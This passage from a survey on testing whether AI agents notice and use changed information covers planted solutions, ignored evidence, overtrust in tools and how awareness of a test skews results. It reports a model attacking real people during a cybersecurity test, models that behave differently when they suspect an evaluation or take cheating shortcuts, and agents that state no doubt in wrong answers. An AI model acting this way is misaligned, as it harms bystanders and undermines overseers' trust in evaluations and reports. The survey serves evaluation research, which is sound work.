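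One such input doesn't catch every wrong program. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna, a newer and stronger model. GPT-5.6-luna's percentages are rough because it wrote few wrong programs, but its remaining mistakes were harder to find. For a capable agent, a tester should therefore write several inputs for each change and confirm that the old code gives a wrong result on every input.

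## Measuring whether the agent saw the difference and used it

If a calendar service renames its `start_time` field and an agent still writes the old name, the agent may never have opened the documentation, or it may have read the new name and written the old one anyway. The final score is the same in both cases, but the first agent needs to look things up and the second needs to act on what it has read. A tester has to record what happens between the request and the result to tell them apart.

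### A chain of checkpoints

| Checkpoint | How to record it | How the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could reach the information | Write down the path and have a script follow it with the agent's own tools | The script may get the whole page while the harness cuts it short for the agent |
| The information entered the agent's context | Search the exact messages the harness sent to the model | The harness may have shortened or deleted the text before the agent had to act |
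| The agent mentioned it | Search the reasoning trace, or have a judge model read it | A model can use a fact without writing it down, or list it without seeing that it matters |
| The action fitted it | Compare the call with both the right action and the habitual one | The agent may have guessed |
| The agent checked the result | Look for a read-back after the last change | The agent may read back a wrong result and leave it |
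| The final report was true | Compare the message with the stored state | Vague messages are hard to mark |

A program can record most of these from the log of calls and the stored data, but mentions and final reports usually need a judge model. An agent can act correctly without mentioning the difference, so a missing mention helps explain a failure but isn't a failure in itself.

Each rate should count only the runs that passed the previous checkpoint. Suppose the new field name, `begins_at`, enters the context in 60 of 100 runs, and the agent uses it in 45 of those 60 and in none of the others. The agent succeeds in 45% of all runs, but in 75% of the runs where it had the name. Of its 55 failures, 40 come from never opening the documentation and 15 from not using the name after opening it.

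The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no benchmark in its catalogue that follows information from its source to the outcome. Xu and colleagues came close in their experiment with outdated experience, which recorded lookups, first calls, read-backs and final messages. Most other studies measure one or two steps.

### Solutions left in plain view

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents use information they have seen. They placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the working directory. For AppWorld, which has everyday tasks in simulated apps, it was an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete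 solution to this task".

A program recorded two events. Discovery means that a command brought the file name or the help text into the agent's context. Interaction means that the agent issued a command referring to the solution, for example to open or run it. Each agent tried each task ten times. The scores discovery@k and interaction@k estimate the probability that the event happens at least once in *k* attempts. If it happened in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

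1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, all lack the event. The final score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent opened the solution in 4 of its 10 attempts at a task. For *k* = 1, the estimate is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. For *k* = 3, it is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. An agent that usually ignores the solution can therefore score high at a large *k*. If the agent will get only one attempt in real use, interaction@1 is the relevant figure.

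The table gives discovery@1 followed by interaction@1. The third model is a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers fine-tuned on terminal tasks.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2%, 37.1% | 78.6%, 49.9% | 79.7%, 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2%, 17.4% | 53.4%, 5.9% | 93.9%, 14.8% |
| AppWorld | 97.5%, 0.5% | 100.0%, 0.3% | 90.8%, 6.3% |

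The agents used the solutions so rarely that having them available did little to improve their success rates. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench and from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld.

Interaction is a loose measure because the program only checked whether the agent's commands contained the solution's name. A command that deleted the file would count, but one that printed every file in the directory might not. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to find the file and run it, the agent interacted with the file in 95.0% of runs but succeeded in only 81.7%. So in at least 13% of runs, the agent referred to a complete solution and still failed.

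#### What raised and lowered the rates

With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b used the solutions more often. On Terminal-Bench, interaction@1 rose from 11.1% at low effort to 37.1% at high effort. The agent also discovered more solutions at high effort, but interaction rose from 17.7% to 45.7% even among the runs where it discovered one. On AppWorld, interaction stayed below 1% at every effort level.

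Extra tools had the opposite effect. Adding a file editor to the plain command line on SWE-Bench lowered interaction from 17.4% to 11.3% in one harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing right away instead of looking around first. They also write that the configurations with the most interaction did best on the unmodified benchmarks, which is true of the prompts they tried but not of the editor. In the second harness, the editor raised success on the original SWE-Bench from 5.8% to 50.8%, so removing it to get more interaction would do more harm than good.

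On Terminal-Bench, interaction was 23.1% with a basic prompt and 37.1% with one that also told the agent to explore and to investigate every file it found. The second prompt also raised success on the original tasks from 40.0% to 44.5%. The Terminal-Bench figures in the table come from the second prompt, so an agent with ordinary instructions would probably ignore more. Interaction reached 53.3% when the researchers interrupted the agent at the moment of discovery and asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Interrupting the agent is useful for diagnosis, but using it as a remedy requires software that can already identify which observation matters.

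On AppWorld, narrow fine-tuning made agents better at the usual task but less likely to use the solution. A model trained only on AppWorld tasks solved 43.8% of the original tasks at the first attempt, while one trained on a broader mix of terminal tasks solved 34.7%. But the AppWorld-trained model's interaction rate was 3.7%, compared with 6.3% for the terminal-trained model. Training in the same domain doesn't always reduce use of the solutions. On SWE-Bench, a model trained on software bugs used them more often than the terminal-trained model did. Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of training agents to use what they find, including one in which files disappeared and came back during a task, but none raised the interaction rate.

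#### Whether the agents were avoiding a cheat

An agent may leave a supplied answer unused because using it looks like cheating, and many developers would want the agent to leave it unused. Engländer and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the agents suspected a trap. For runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 discovered the solution but didn't touch it, they had a judge model read the three turns after each discovery. The judge found no case of suspicion. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. In more than 96% of the SWE-Bench runs, the agent never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned it in 50.0% of the runs, and in another 44.6% mentioned it without planning to open it.

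This doesn't fully answer the objection. The judge had no category for "using this would be cheating", so it would have had to put such a remark in another category. A model can also avoid something without writing down why.

Two other results are more helpful. The agents interacted more as reasoning increased, which the researchers point out should not happen if they were deliberately avoiding the solution. And when the researchers named the Terminal-Bench file `README.md`, which doesn't suggest a leaked answer, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as before. Avoidance therefore probably doesn't explain most of the Terminal-Bench runs. AppWorld is less clear, because its help text openly offers the solution and the researchers did not try a neutral version.

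Solution injection also differs from a test of habit because the usual approach still works, so ignoring the file is at worst a missed opportunity. A tester can solve both problems by planting a fact the user would want the agent to use. For example, in the version of the calendar service where `start_time` sets when invitations go out, the help text could name the new field. Discovery would mean that this line entered the agent's context, and interaction would mean that the agent used the right field. Using it would not be cheating, and an agent that ignored the line would book the meeting wrongly.

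### When the instruction leaves out the deciding fact

*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents notice facts that the user hasn't mentioned. The agents work in simulated rooms described in text. Some instructions specify the action, such as putting a certain cup on a certain table. Others leave the agent to find out which cup is heaviest, that cleaning requires a cloth, or that a table is too heavy for one agent to lift. The paper reports success rates of 85% to 96% when the instruction specifies the action and 29% to 53% when feasibility depends on something the instruction leaves out.

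This gap greatly overstates how often the agents failed to notice. The lower range matches the scores for the hardest category, compound collaboration, in which agents also have to find tools and coordinate several steps. One example, "cooperatively repair the malfunctioning television", even tells them to cooperate. Both ranges leave out the three smallest models, which mostly failed at direct commands too. A closer comparison is between tasks that tell the agents to cooperate and tasks where they have to notice that one agent isn't enough.

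| Model | Told to cooperate | Has to notice the need | Compound collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5 | 93.0% | 92.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 77.5% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0% | 63.0% | 36.0% |

The two newer models scored almost as well when the instruction left out the need to cooperate, while the two older ones scored 12.5 and 19 points lower. The tasks aren't matched pairs, so small differences mean little.

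Wang and colleagues also ran a version that gave the agents a complete description of the environment at the start, so they didn't have to search. This raised success on tool tasks by up to 27.6 points, so finding the tool had been a large part of the difficulty. But it lowered success by up to 22.9 points on tasks where the agents had to notice that they needed help, perhaps because the relevant weight was now one detail among many. So if an agent still fails when the deciding fact is in its context, the tester should try giving it that fact without the surrounding detail.

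### Evidence gathered and left unused

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do with the evidence they collect. The agents worked on tasks such as identifying an unknown compound from its spectra, across eight scientific domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and commitment in a sample of the runs, then drew links between them. Evidence counted as unused if it had no link to any later judgement or hypothesis.

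Agents left evidence unused in 68% of the traces and made an untested claim in 53%. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%. The table gives the share of traces with each pattern, by model.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Claim never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
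| Belief revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |

These figures are easy to misread. A trace counts in the first row if it has even one unused result, so an agent that collects more evidence has more chances to be counted there. If an agent overlooked 5% of its results at random, it would leave at least one unused in 23% of traces with 5 results and in 64% of traces with 20. This may be why Claude, which performed best and made the most tool calls, looks worst in the first row. Some results also don't need to be used. The rate was highest, at 82%, in domains where the agent mostly carries out a known procedure, and many tool replies there may only confirm that a step worked. The 26% also includes traces in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it had no reason to revise anything.

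The labelling may also have inflated the figures for unused evidence, because the labelling model was instructed to leave out a link if it was uncertain. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they reviewed, but they seem to have reviewed only existing labels, which would not reveal missing links. The harness may also have raised the figures. When a conversation grew too long, it cut earlier tool results to 100 characters, so an agent might no longer have had the evidence when it needed it.

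Individual traces are more convincing. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that a compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent wrote that the compound wasn't an isopropyl ester, then dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer. It had the evidence in its context and had interpreted it correctly, so it failed when choosing how to act. Models that played refuted chess moves anyway showed the same pattern.

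N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that even with clear contrary evidence, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". The counts support a weaker claim, since Claude revised a belief in 41% of its traces. All three models are also old now. The study doesn't record which answer each agent would have given by default, so it shows that the agents used evidence poorly but not that habit was the cause.

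Models can also make the opposite mistake and overreact to new data. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes tests in which models repeatedly chose candidates to try in biochemical experiments. The researchers estimated each model's beliefs in two ways. A judge inferred them from the reasoning trace, and a separate calculation inferred them from the candidates the model chose. The two estimates agreed well, and they showed the models overreacting. Comparing the beliefs inferred from a trace with those inferred from actions is a good check on any judge that reads traces.

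A tester can also have the agent keep the record itself. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a protocol in which the agent gives each hypothesis a probability and ties every change to a piece of evidence. Agents that were only asked to plan never wrote down a belief and updated it. The protocol makes the link between evidence and belief much easier to follow, but it may also make the agent more careful. The tester should therefore run the same cases without it, unless the agent will also use it at work.

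### What agents tell the user

Users often see only the final message, so they may not learn about a conflict that the agent noticed but didn't mention. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions that all of them could usually answer correctly. In the simplest experiment, a model read a document supporting a wrong answer, then chose an answer and justified it in two to four sentences. A judge checked whether the model had pointed out the contradiction.

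Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. GPT-5.4 did so most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning traces than in their answers, so they noticed some conflicts that they never told the user about. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it more often in its answers than in its traces. A tester who read only the answers or only the traces would therefore underestimate what some of the models had noticed.

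Models that flagged the conflict in their answers were much more likely to keep the right answer. Luo and colleagues call it "silent adoption" when a model follows the false document without flagging the conflict, and they write that the model never registers the conflict in these cases. But they classified the cases by the answer alone, so some models may have noted the conflict in their reasoning.

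In a second experiment, the models used the documents for realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A test built on implausible falsehoods will therefore make an agent look more likely to report conflicts than it is. The models also occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct, so the test needs accurate documents as a control.

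In these experiments the model's prior knowledge was right and the document was wrong, so a model that always followed the document would fail. The same model would succeed in the calendar example, where the documentation is right. Flagging the conflict helps in both cases, because the user can then check which source is right.

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied agents whose prior belief was wrong. For the part of the study that used research tasks, they had each model answer the questions without tools and then asked whether it stood by its answers. They kept the questions where it stood by a wrong one. A GPT-5 judge then helped to compute three scores:

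- **Identify** measures whether the agent recognised a conflict or a gap in its knowledge during the run. It combines precision and recall, so an agent that reports a conflict everywhere loses points.
- **Solve** is the share of runs with such a recognition in which the agent then made a new tool call and finished without repeating an earlier call.
- **Escalate** is the share of wrong answers for which the final message admitted some uncertainty.

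The coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90.0% on Identify, 37.9% on Solve and 0.0% on Escalate on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. It answered 55.2% of 116 questions correctly and admitted no doubt in any of its roughly 52 wrong answers. On another set, GAIA, its Escalate score was 50%, but that is based on only two wrong answers. Testers should always report the number of cases behind such a rate.

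A short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts made agents express doubt far more often. The Escalate score measures how often an agent expresses doubt when its answer is wrong. On MoNaCo, a set of questions that require many documents, the instruction raised GPT-5's Escalate score from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The model could evidently express doubt when asked, though some of that doubt may have been indiscriminate. An agent that doubted everything would score 100%, so a tester should also report how often the agent expresses doubt about correct answers.

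The judge is another source of error. Sun and colleagues had three people label 50 examples for Identify and 50 for Escalate. The judge agreed with the majority on 70% of the Identify examples and 72% of the Escalate examples, while the people agreed with each other on 76% and 85%. With a judge this unreliable, we can't conclude anything from a difference of a few points between two agents, but the difference between 90% and zero is too large for labelling errors to explain.

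### Reading the model's internal states

Even a complete log can't show whether a model registered a fact it never wrote down. Researchers with access to the model's weights can examine its internal activity instead. One common tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values trained to predict something such as whether the next action will be a mistake.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, applied probes to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. At each step, the harness gave the model a list of the actions possible on the page. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Most often, the model tried to use an element the page didn't have, such as a search box. On a car dealer's page, for example, it tried to type into a search field when it should have clicked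 a link labelled "Shop". This looks like habit, since so many websites have a search box, but the researchers did not measure the model's defaults separately.

A probe could predict these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would score a random invalid action above a random valid one 80% of the time. The researchers then used a similar probe, trained on the moment when the model starts to name the element, to push the model's internal activity away from the error. This corrected 85% of the invalid actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At the same error rate, it would cut the invalid actions in every 1,000 from 326 to about 96. A valid action can still be the wrong one for the task, so the gain in completed tasks may be smaller.

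The probe had learned partly from the format of the list. When the researchers changed the list from JSON, a structured data format, to numbered text, the probe was much worse at predicting errors and the correction lost much of its effect. A tester should therefore train a probe on several formats and test it on one that it hasn't seen.

Predicting an error doesn't show that the model saw the difference, either. The probe might detect an early commitment to searching, whether or not the model contained the information that the page had no search box. To find out, a tester could train another probe to detect whether a page has a search box, then apply it to the runs in which the agent tries to use a missing one. If this second probe is still correct on those runs, the information was present in the model when it made the mistake, just as information about the winning moves was present in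 the chess network. Even then, the model may not have used that information to choose its action.

Finding the cause would normally require a matched pair of runs, so that researchers can copy part of the internal activity from one into the other and see whether the action changes. On live websites, a valid and an invalid action usually come from different pages, with different tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to build pairs by removing the model's chosen valid action from the list, but this produced an invalid action in only 38% of cases. The two runs then diverged after a single step, so the researchers could no longer compare them. The history was also a problem, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same element earlier and could recover its name from the history when the researchers corrupted the list.

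Testers can avoid some of these problems by working with a saved copy of a page. They can remove the search box from the page and every mention of it from the history, leave the rest unchanged, and compare only the next action.

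## Telling this failure from other errors

An agent that picks the wrong action in 45 of 100 conflict cases may be acting out of habit. But the changed task may also be harder, or the agent may have misunderstood the change, found the instructions ambiguous, or had good reason to distrust what it read. It may also have suspected a test and guessed wrongly what the test was for. The easiest evidence to get for separating these explanations is which wrong actions the agent took, since the results already include them.

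### Counting the kinds of error

In an invented test, each of 100 conflict cases has four options: the right action, the habitual one and two others that are also wrong. The agent makes 45 errors, and 36 of them are the habitual action. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, each would get 45/3 = 15, so the habitual action has 21 more than expected. Chance doesn't explain a gap this large, because 36 is more than six standard deviations above 15. The standard deviation, assuming independent cases and errors equally likely to fall on each wrong option, is √(45 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 3.2.

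The excess of 21 understates the pull of the habitual action, because the figure of 15 assumes that all 45 errors were random. The two other wrong options got nine errors between them, or 4.5 each. If random slips fall evenly across the three wrong options, about 4.5 of the 36 habitual answers were slips too. That leaves about 31 caused by habit or something else that favors the same answer.

An even spread of errors is the wrong baseline when some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose the four options for a meeting's start are `begins_at`, `start_time`, `location` and `title`. A careless agent with no habit would almost never put a time in `location`, so nearly all its errors would be `start_time`. Similarly, in numerical answers, near misses are more common than large errors. In the base-9 sum 27 + 35, the habitual answer of 62 is one below the right answer of 63, so the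 fair comparison is with 64, which is one above.

If there is no such twin, the tester can put the same options in an unfamiliar setting where the agent has no habit, much as Malek and colleagues disguised their puzzles. If 20 of every 45 errors there are still for the suspect option, the tester should compare 36 with 20.

A large excess of usual answers rules out random slips but few other explanations. An agent will write the usual `start_time` if it thinks the new field name is a misprint or distrusts the documentation. An agent that finds the new rule too hard may also guess the usual answer. Each explanation needs its own control.

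### The changed task may be harder

The main control for difficulty is the matched pair. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a comparison can be without it. Coding agents generated 36 small game worlds for the study. Words have their usual meanings in 28 of them and inverted meanings in the other eight, where poison restores health and water reduces it. Seven models played in all the worlds, and each score is the reward as a percentage of an estimated maximum.

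The models averaged 40.7% in the eight worlds with inverted meanings and 34.9% in the ordinary worlds, and six of the seven models did better with inverted meanings. If the inverted meanings had confused the models, their scores should have been lower. But this result doesn't show that misleading words do no harm, because the two groups of worlds also had different rules and goals, and the researchers suspected that the inverted ones were easier.

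To check whether the inversion itself made the tasks harder, researchers inverted only what the agent saw in three worlds and left the rules and rewards unchanged. They report that performance fell by 68.8%. The inversion did add difficulty, which had not been visible in the easier worlds.

This second experiment used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some of its instructions were false. In a grid world, the legend labeled dots as paths and hash signs as obstacles when the reverse was true, so an agent that headed for the dots was following its instructions as well as its habits. A cleaner test would describe the inversion truthfully and add a version with neutral words, such as "liquid A" and "liquid B" for poison and water. If an agent scored 80% with the usual words, 65% with neutral ones and 35% with inverted ones, it would have lost 15 points because a helpful cue disappeared and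 another 30 because the cue became misleading. Only those 30 points could be due to habit.

### The agent may not have understood the change

Gemini scored 26.7%, 0% and 8.6% in the three altered worlds, but for different reasons. In the grid world, it began surrounded by apparent obstacles, moved through one and concluded that the legend was reversed. It then searched so inefficiently that it did not find the treasure in its 40 steps. This was a planning failure, because the model was no longer relying on the usual meaning of the symbols.

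In a pixel-art world, the display showed colour 0 as 15 and colour 15 as 0. The model saw neighbouring squares marked 15, 15 and 11, wrote 15 in the gap and got an error. It kept doing this for many steps without working out that the scale was reversed.

The third world is harder to interpret. The agent had to find a weak spot in a field whose strength ran from 0 to 3, and the display reversed that scale. Zhang and colleagues say the model often grasped the inversion, citing that it suspected flipped labels and headed for zones marked 0. But by their description of the reversal, the target would have appeared as 3. The model may have suspected an inversion without knowing which way it went. A remark that something seems reversed is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a correct answer about what follows from the change.

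Asking such a question before the task draws the agent's attention to the change, and asking it afterwards in a fresh session doesn't show what the agent had taken in when it acted. The tester can instead save the agent's context just before the action and run two copies, one that acts and one that answers a question such as "Which field holds the start time?" A right answer combined with a habitual action means the agent could work out the fact but didn't use it. Cases with a wrong answer belong in a separate count.

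The two copies can disagree even when the stakes are high. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of a security incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people unconnected to its task during a cybersecurity test. In the replays, the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people.

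### The instructions may have been ambiguous

Testers know what their own cases are supposed to mean, so they can easily miss other readings. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took more care over this than most in *KC-Bench*, which tests whether agents notice conflicts between what a user tells them, their own knowledge and what their tools return. Human reviewers kept 238 of more than 1,000 generated tasks, requiring each to have exactly one identifiable conflict, evidence that the agent could reach and no unintended ambiguity.

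Even so, one of their examples is doubtful. A simulated user asks for the import tariff on sushi, based on its country of origin, and believes sushi originated in Korea. The agent is supposed to point out that it came from Japan. Most agents used Korea and failed. But for customs purposes, the country of origin is normally where the goods were made, regardless of the dish's history, so an agent that applied the Korean tariff may have read the request sensibly. One model failed half the tasks about where foods come from, and the others failed all of them. When nearly every model fails every case of one type, the tester should recheck the cases before blaming the models.

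The reviewers checked each task against the expected tool calls, so they knew the intended answer. A stronger control is to give the cases to several people who don't know what the test is for and see whether they choose the same action. If they disagree, the case needs rewriting. The tester can also add a sentence that settles the meaning, as Yan and colleagues did when they told models to take odd puzzles literally. Such a sentence also alerts the model to the change, so it is best to run the case both with and without it.

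### The agent may have had good reason for distrust

Documentation is often wrong. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built navigation, cooking and game environments in which an agent's guidance can be incomplete, outdated or meant for a different situation. An agent that has learned to discount such guidance will seem to act out of habit in a test where the guidance is correct. For example, an agent can reasonably doubt a single line of documentation that names `begins_at` when everything else it has seen suggests `start_time`.

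A tester can control for distrust by putting the new parameter name in both the documentation and the tool definition, and letting the agent confirm it with a harmless trial call. If the agent sees the trial call succeed but still writes the old name, `start_time`, in the real booking, distrust is no longer a plausible explanation. The tester can also vary the source's credibility. If habitual actions become rarer as the source becomes more credible, distrust accounted for some of them.

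### The opposite error

An agent can also trust a source too much, and give up a right answer because a tool returned something else.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a second model to summarise documents, and a program to run code. They then altered only the part of each result that mattered for the answer. For example, results for a question about Germany's chancellor named the former chancellor Olaf Scholz. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent repeated the false content in its final answer. The override rate is the same share among only the items the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages for plausible errors.

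| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The adoption rate alone doesn't show a fault, since people give models search tools because the models' knowledge is incomplete. Even an override can be sensible when a fact changes often and the model's memory may be out of date. But the search results overrode correct answers more than half the time even on facts that never change. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

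The researchers multiplied or divided the true code output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems. The four GPT models in this test solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own, but accepted the false output on 49% to 60% of those they could solve. When six of the models received the same false numbers from the user instead of the tool, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The agent's access to the tool also differed between the two conditions, so the source of the number may not explain the whole drop.

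In the code runs where they adopted a false result, two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and usually also wrote down the correct value. The chess players that refuted a move and then played it behaved similarly, except that the agents here gave up their own knowledge.

Stronger models made the same error less often. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of about half and override rates of 33% to 40%.

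Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to the false search results and told six models to take the labels into account. On average, the models adopted the false results 74.9% of the time when the label was "High" and 70.3% when it was "Low", so they hardly adjusted their trust to a source's stated quality. Careful distrust is therefore a less likely explanation when such models ignore good documentation, although the experiment covered only false results.

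#### When the agent could have checked

An agent that receives a false search result often has only its memory to check it against. In *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) made sure that the agent could find the truth. In one scenario, the agent has to choose the current address for exporting a report. According to an old note, `/legacy-export` has worked repeatedly and `/v2/export` failed. But the current registry, which the agent can open, lists `/v2/export` as the accepted route.

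The researchers ran 55 such cases five times each on 14 combinations of a model and a harness. The agents took the false path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code took it least often, in 55.3% of its runs, and never in the database migration scenario. In the run the researchers examined from that scenario, it found that a downloaded script would overwrite its decision and checked the current records first.

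Sheng and colleagues say these rates come from a stress test and don't estimate how often agents fail in real use. They also used feedback from each round of runs to write the next round of cases, which may have made the cases more deceptive. Still, an agent that had opened the registry and given it more weight than the old note would have passed the export case.

#### False claims from the user

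The wrong information can also come from the user. In 71 KC-Bench tasks, the user states something false, such as the wrong birthplace for a historical figure. The agents had standing instructions to correct false premises before using a tool, so politeness doesn't justify accepting the false claim. Success ranged from 7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 68% for MiniMax-M3.

Lyu and colleagues report a best result of seven correct on the 27 birthplace tasks. They noticed that agents began to reason correctly only when the simulated user sounded less certain, which suggests that the agents already had the right fact. The birthplace tasks are better evidence than the sushi example because a person's birthplace has no second meaning in customs law.

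### Scoring both errors

An agent can score well on a test made up only of renamed fields by believing whatever its tools return, and on a test made up only of false results by ignoring its tools. So a test needs cases where the source is right and the agent's default is wrong, as well as cases where the reverse is true. The table shows what three invented agents would score.

| Invented agent | Habitual-action rate when the source is right | Adoption rate when the source is wrong |
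|---|---|---|
| Always believes its tools | 0% | 100% |
| Always follows its habit | 100% | 0% |
| Checks before acting | 10% | 15% |

The first two agents have the same average error rate of 50% but have opposite faults and need opposite remedies. Testers should therefore report both rates instead of combining them into one score.

Both halves of the test must also contain something that lets the agent distinguish a good source from a bad one, such as a current registry or a trial call. Without it, the agent has no way to determine which half it is in, and the two rates only measure how readily it trusts sources. The search experiment by Yang and colleagues comes close to having this problem, because they fixed one false answer for each question, so searching again would probably have returned the same answer.

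Their experiment with added instructions shows why both rates matter. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy when the tool was right, then the adoption rate when it was wrong, both averaged over six models.

| Added instruction | Web search | Document summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2%, 75.4% | 68.1%, 39.0% | 99.8%, 40.2% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 90.9%, 67.6% | 63.7%, 29.3% | 100.0%, 31.2% |
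| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2%, 70.0% | 69.9%, 35.2% | 99.9%, 30.4% |

Adoption alone is not enough to judge which policy is best. In search and summaries, comparing results with prior knowledge reduced adoption the most, but it also made the agents reject some correct results, which lowered their accuracy with those tools by three to four points. Verifying results reduced adoption by less but barely lowered accuracy.

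A model's accuracy when it is given correct results is an imprecise measure here, because it includes questions the model could already answer. A more precise measure would count how often the model accepts the correct result, using only questions it gets wrong on its own.

### The agent may have suspected a test

A calendar with strange field names, or a game in which captures explode, may make an agent suspect that it is being tested, which could shift its score in either direction. The agent may read the documentation more carefully than it would in real work, so its habits look weaker than they are. It may also take the new field name for a trap and keep using `start_time`, which makes its habits look stronger than they are.

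*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Testers of such a model have to assume that suspicion is normal. Discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test could leave hardly any runs.

The figure comes from tests of alignment, so it doesn't show that tests of habit are invalid. A booking request with one renamed field may look much more ordinary than an alignment test. An agent can also consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, or believe it and still act as it always would.

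In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) makes this last distinction about the same model. Anthropic's audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Testing for habit requires knowing both the direction and the size of that effect.

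#### Measuring the effect

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

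*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, reports a larger effect from adding a single line. The task was designed to tempt an agent into cheating, and the line told the agent that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

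The two results may be consistent. A line about measuring "agent behaviour" hints at the test's purpose, so it is closer to stating the objective than to just announcing a test. The two results also come from different models and tasks, and the forum result comes from a single environment.

In a test of habit, the tester can run every matched pair with and without a neutral line announcing a test. If the rate of habitual actions changes, the agent's belief that it is being tested is affecting the result. If the rate stays the same, the agent may be indifferent to being tested, or it may have suspected a test already. To distinguish these, the tester can also make the case look less like a test and see whether the rate changes. The agent's guess about the test's purpose is also worth recording, because it seems to matter more than the suspicion itself.

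An agent's remark that it is in a simulation shouldn't excuse a failure. In the replays of the security incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its reasons were invalid. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same applies to habitual actions, because "this is probably a simulation" may itself be a default that the agent picked up from training or earlier tests and can apply where it is false.

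### Deviations that nobody planted

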